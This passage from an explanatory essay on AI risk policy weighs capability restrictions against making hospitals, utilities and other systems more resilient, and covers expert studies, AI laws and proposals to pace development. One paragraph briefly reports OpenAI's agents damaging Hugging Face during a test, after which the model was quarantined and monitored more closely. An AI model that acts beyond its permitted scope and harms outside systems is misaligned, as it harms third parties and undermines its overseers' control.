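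They also cite the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that governments can misjudge a new technology. But encryption mainly protects the people who use it, so it is a weaker guide to models that can break into other people's networks.

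Other critics object to the word "normal". The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* responds to an interview in which Narayanan described a future where chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI. The post argues that such systems would be close to artificial general intelligence, AI that thinks about as flexibly as a person, and that "normal" is a strange word for them. The objection is partly about labels, but it matters for policy because Narayanan and Kapoor rely on people staying in control. A chief executive who routinely follows an AI's advice has given up much of that control.

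Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. If so, developers will sometimes discover a dangerous capability only after releasing a model. That favours caution before release, as well as defences that don't depend on predicting the threat, such as offline backups and clean indoor air.

The attack on Hugging Face gives mixed evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI systems to gain access to important decisions only after behaving well where less was at stake, and expected developers to shut down and redesign any that misbehaved. OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test, before anyone had trusted them with an important job. But OpenAI then quarantined the model and strengthened its monitoring, which is roughly the correction Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

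### What each approach can cost

Nonproliferation tends to become more intrusive as capabilities get cheaper. Kapoor and Narayanan note that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They think AI has no equally good physical bottleneck. To keep a capability scarce, governments might have to restrict open-weight models, paid access to closed models and perhaps even the movement of researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction where they would stop.

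Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this question. They would ban the open release of models above certain capability levels, such as that of an expert virologist. They prefer liability to licences for AI developers because good safety practice changes too quickly for licensing rules to keep up, but they would still track every high-end chip.

Nonproliferation can also fail everywhere at once if a thief publishes a model's parameters or someone finds a much cheaper way to train one. Having fewer developers makes theft less likely, but it also means a flaw in one model can affect a larger share of users. If ten companies each have a 3% yearly chance of losing a dangerous model to thieves, there is a 26% chance each year that at least one will. With two companies, the chance is 6%, but if users are spread evenly among the companies' models, a flaw in one model would affect half of all users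 instead of a tenth.

The chip controls could also add a weakness. If chips need regular permission to run, an intruder who took over the system that grants permission might be able to shut down AI services across a country.

Resilience has the opposite problem because thousands of organisations have to act. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to get help to small hospitals and utilities. Restricting a few companies is easier because a president can do much of it alone.

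An attempt to protect American water supplies shows how easily such efforts stall. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of public water systems. Three states sued, with support from water industry groups, and an appeals court put the requirement on hold. The agency withdrew it that October. The objections were substantive, concerning the agency's legal authority and the cost to small utilities.

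Partial success helps more under this approach. If only 40% of hospitals improve their security, those hospitals are safer, although attackers may turn to the other 60%. By contrast, protecting nine of ten copies of a dangerous model achieves little if a thief publishes the tenth.

### Halving the risk

A simplified version of the risk formulas shows why there is no general answer about which to do first:

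Risk = Capability × Vulnerability

Capability here means how much dangerous capability attackers can get. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 3%, halving either factor lowers it to 1.5%, and halving both lowers it to 0.75%. Like the longer formulas, this one is only a rough guide, since attackers respond to what defenders do. But halving either factor reduces the risk equally, so the choice of which to halve first depends on how much each halving costs and how long it takes.

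For example, suppose limits on access cost $2 billion a year and halve the yearly risk while they hold, removing 1.5 percentage points a year at about $1.3 billion a point. Suppose repairs to fragile systems cost $12 billion in total and also halve the risk, but only once they are finished. If the repairs take four years, they remove 9 points over a decade, also at about $1.3 billion a point. If they take eight years, they remove only 3 points, at $4 billion a point. A slow repair can therefore be a poor choice over ten years even if it would be a good one over thirty.

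Once one factor has been halved, halving the other removes only 0.75 points a year, so each point costs twice as much. Halving the other factor may still be the best next step, because the first halving of a factor is usually easier than the second. For example, installing existing patches and changing default passwords is cheaper than replacing a hospital's old equipment, and controlling who uses a closed model is easier than stopping criminals from running models that are already public.

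The formula also shows why money spent on reducing vulnerability can seem to achieve nothing even when it helps. If attackers' capability doubles in the time it takes to halve vulnerability, the risk stays at 3%, when it would otherwise have reached 6%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object that the factors aren't independent, because restricting AI can make society more fragile. If limits halved capability but raised vulnerability by a fifth by making everyone depend on a few companies, the risk would fall only from 3% to 1.8%. Open models involve the reverse tradeoff. If they helped defenders halve vulnerability but gave attackers 50% more capability, the risk would fall only to 2.25%. Nobody has good estimates of these side effects, so the dispute over open models is hard to settle with numbers.

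### How priorities are moving

Researchers paid more attention to resilience in 2026. The 2025 edition of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covered resilience in one short subsection of its chapter on controlling AI systems. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues made it one of four main areas, with a chapter that covers incident reporting, defences against cyber and biological attacks, and ways to identify AI agents online.

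This is a sign that resilience is now part of the main agenda, but the document doesn't put it first. It sets research priorities and describes itself as separate from policy. Its more than 100 contributors, from 13 countries, did not all agree on how to rank its goals. The Federation of American Scientists also spreads its effort across the five pillars of its programme.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Alexander Saeri and 187 co-authors, reports a Delphi study of 272 international experts, conducted in three rounds in late 2025. In a Delphi study, participants typically answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds so they can reconsider. The experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk by how likely and how severe the harm would be. They also rated which sectors and groups were most vulnerable and who was most responsible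 for reducing each risk.

They judged all 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. According to the research team's summary, *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing one within five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. The study defines a catastrophe as an event that causes over a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of civilisation.

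The financial threshold is fairly low: ten times the cost of NotPetya, but only about 0.1% of the world's yearly economic output. An event could therefore qualify without mass deaths or a lasting breakdown of essential services. The percentages are also hard to combine. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but the categories probably overlap, since one cyberattack could fall under several of them. Experts who agree to spend three rounds rating AI risks may also be more worried than those who don't. The results are more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the overall chance of disaster.

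Across most of the risks, the experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. MIT Sloan links this to misinformation and loss of trust in the information sector, fraud and cyber risk in finance, and cyberattacks and weapons development in national security. Hospitals and power companies were not in the top three. They might have ranked higher if the experts had considered only cyberattacks and pathogens, because many other AI risks have little to do with hospitals or power companies.

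The experts thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable groups, but assigned most of the responsibility to AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The research team calls this a "responsibility gap", but it doesn't show that capabilities cause more of the risk than fragile systems do. Members of the public can neither test an AI model nor secure a power grid, so they depend on others for protection under both approaches.

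### Who has legal duties?

Lawmakers have also divided the work, though without a common plan. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, place most of their duties concerning catastrophic risk on AI developers. Other laws cover the organisations that an attack might hit. The EU's main cybersecurity law of this kind is the NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022.

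| Law | Who has the duties | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Test models, reduce systemic risks, protect models from theft, report serious incidents |
| SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish and follow a safety framework, report safety incidents within 72 hours |
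| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water | Manage cyber risks, keep backups, give early warning of significant incidents within 24 hours |

The three AI laws regulate capabilities, but they are much milder than the programme of Hendrycks and colleagues. They mainly require developers to assess, manage and disclose risks. None sets a capability level above which a developer may not publish a model's parameters.

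The United States has no single equivalent of NIS2. Hospitals have to protect electronic health data under federal rules, and water systems serving more than 3,300 people have to assess their risks and prepare emergency plans. But an attempt to add cybersecurity to state inspections failed, which left a gap. NIS2 has gaps too, because it leaves out most small organisations.

No law in the table generally requires an AI developer to warn hospitals or water companies that its next model could exploit their equipment. Developers have to report incidents to governments, but by then an attack may already have happened. Requiring warnings before release would suit Toner's strategy well, because defenders could start earlier without anyone permanently restricting the model. The warnings would have to be private to avoid pointing attackers to the same weaknesses.

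### Pacing AI development

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It called for outside evaluators based inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. OpenAI's December proposal for shared capability limits could also slow companies whose safeguards were not ready.

Slower AI development could serve either view. It could give people worried about capabilities time to improve safeguards, prevent theft and learn to control more powerful models, and give those worried about fragile systems time to patch software and expand vaccine production. It is also one of the few measures that help when the AI system itself is the threat, because it can delay the first dangerous model as well as its spread.

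How much time a delay gives defenders depends on whether other developers slow down too. In the earlier example of an adaptation buffer, defenders had 17 months for work that needed 24, so they could protect about 71% of hospitals. If the leading companies delay the first model by 6 months and open-weight developers stay 5 months behind them, defenders get 23 months and can protect 96%.

But if the open-weight developers can reach the capability without following the leaders, they will still publish their model in month 17. Defenders will gain no time and will lose the chance to use a closed model to find flaws before attackers have anything similar. A slowdown by a few American companies could therefore make cyber defence harder unless their Chinese competitors also slowed down. A slowdown would still help with dangers that only the largest companies could create.

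Short pauses achieve little by themselves, but they make more sense if the weakness is in the developer's own systems. A two-week pause, the length of OpenAI's in August 2026, could be long enough to fix a known fault in a company's monitoring, but it would cover only about 2% of a 24-month programme to protect hospitals.

Supporters of the two views could therefore agree to start a slowdown but disagree about when to end it. Someone focused on capabilities might want to end it once the next model had passed its tests and its developer could keep the parameters safe. Someone focused on fragile systems might want to wait until most hospitals had installed their patches, which could take years longer.
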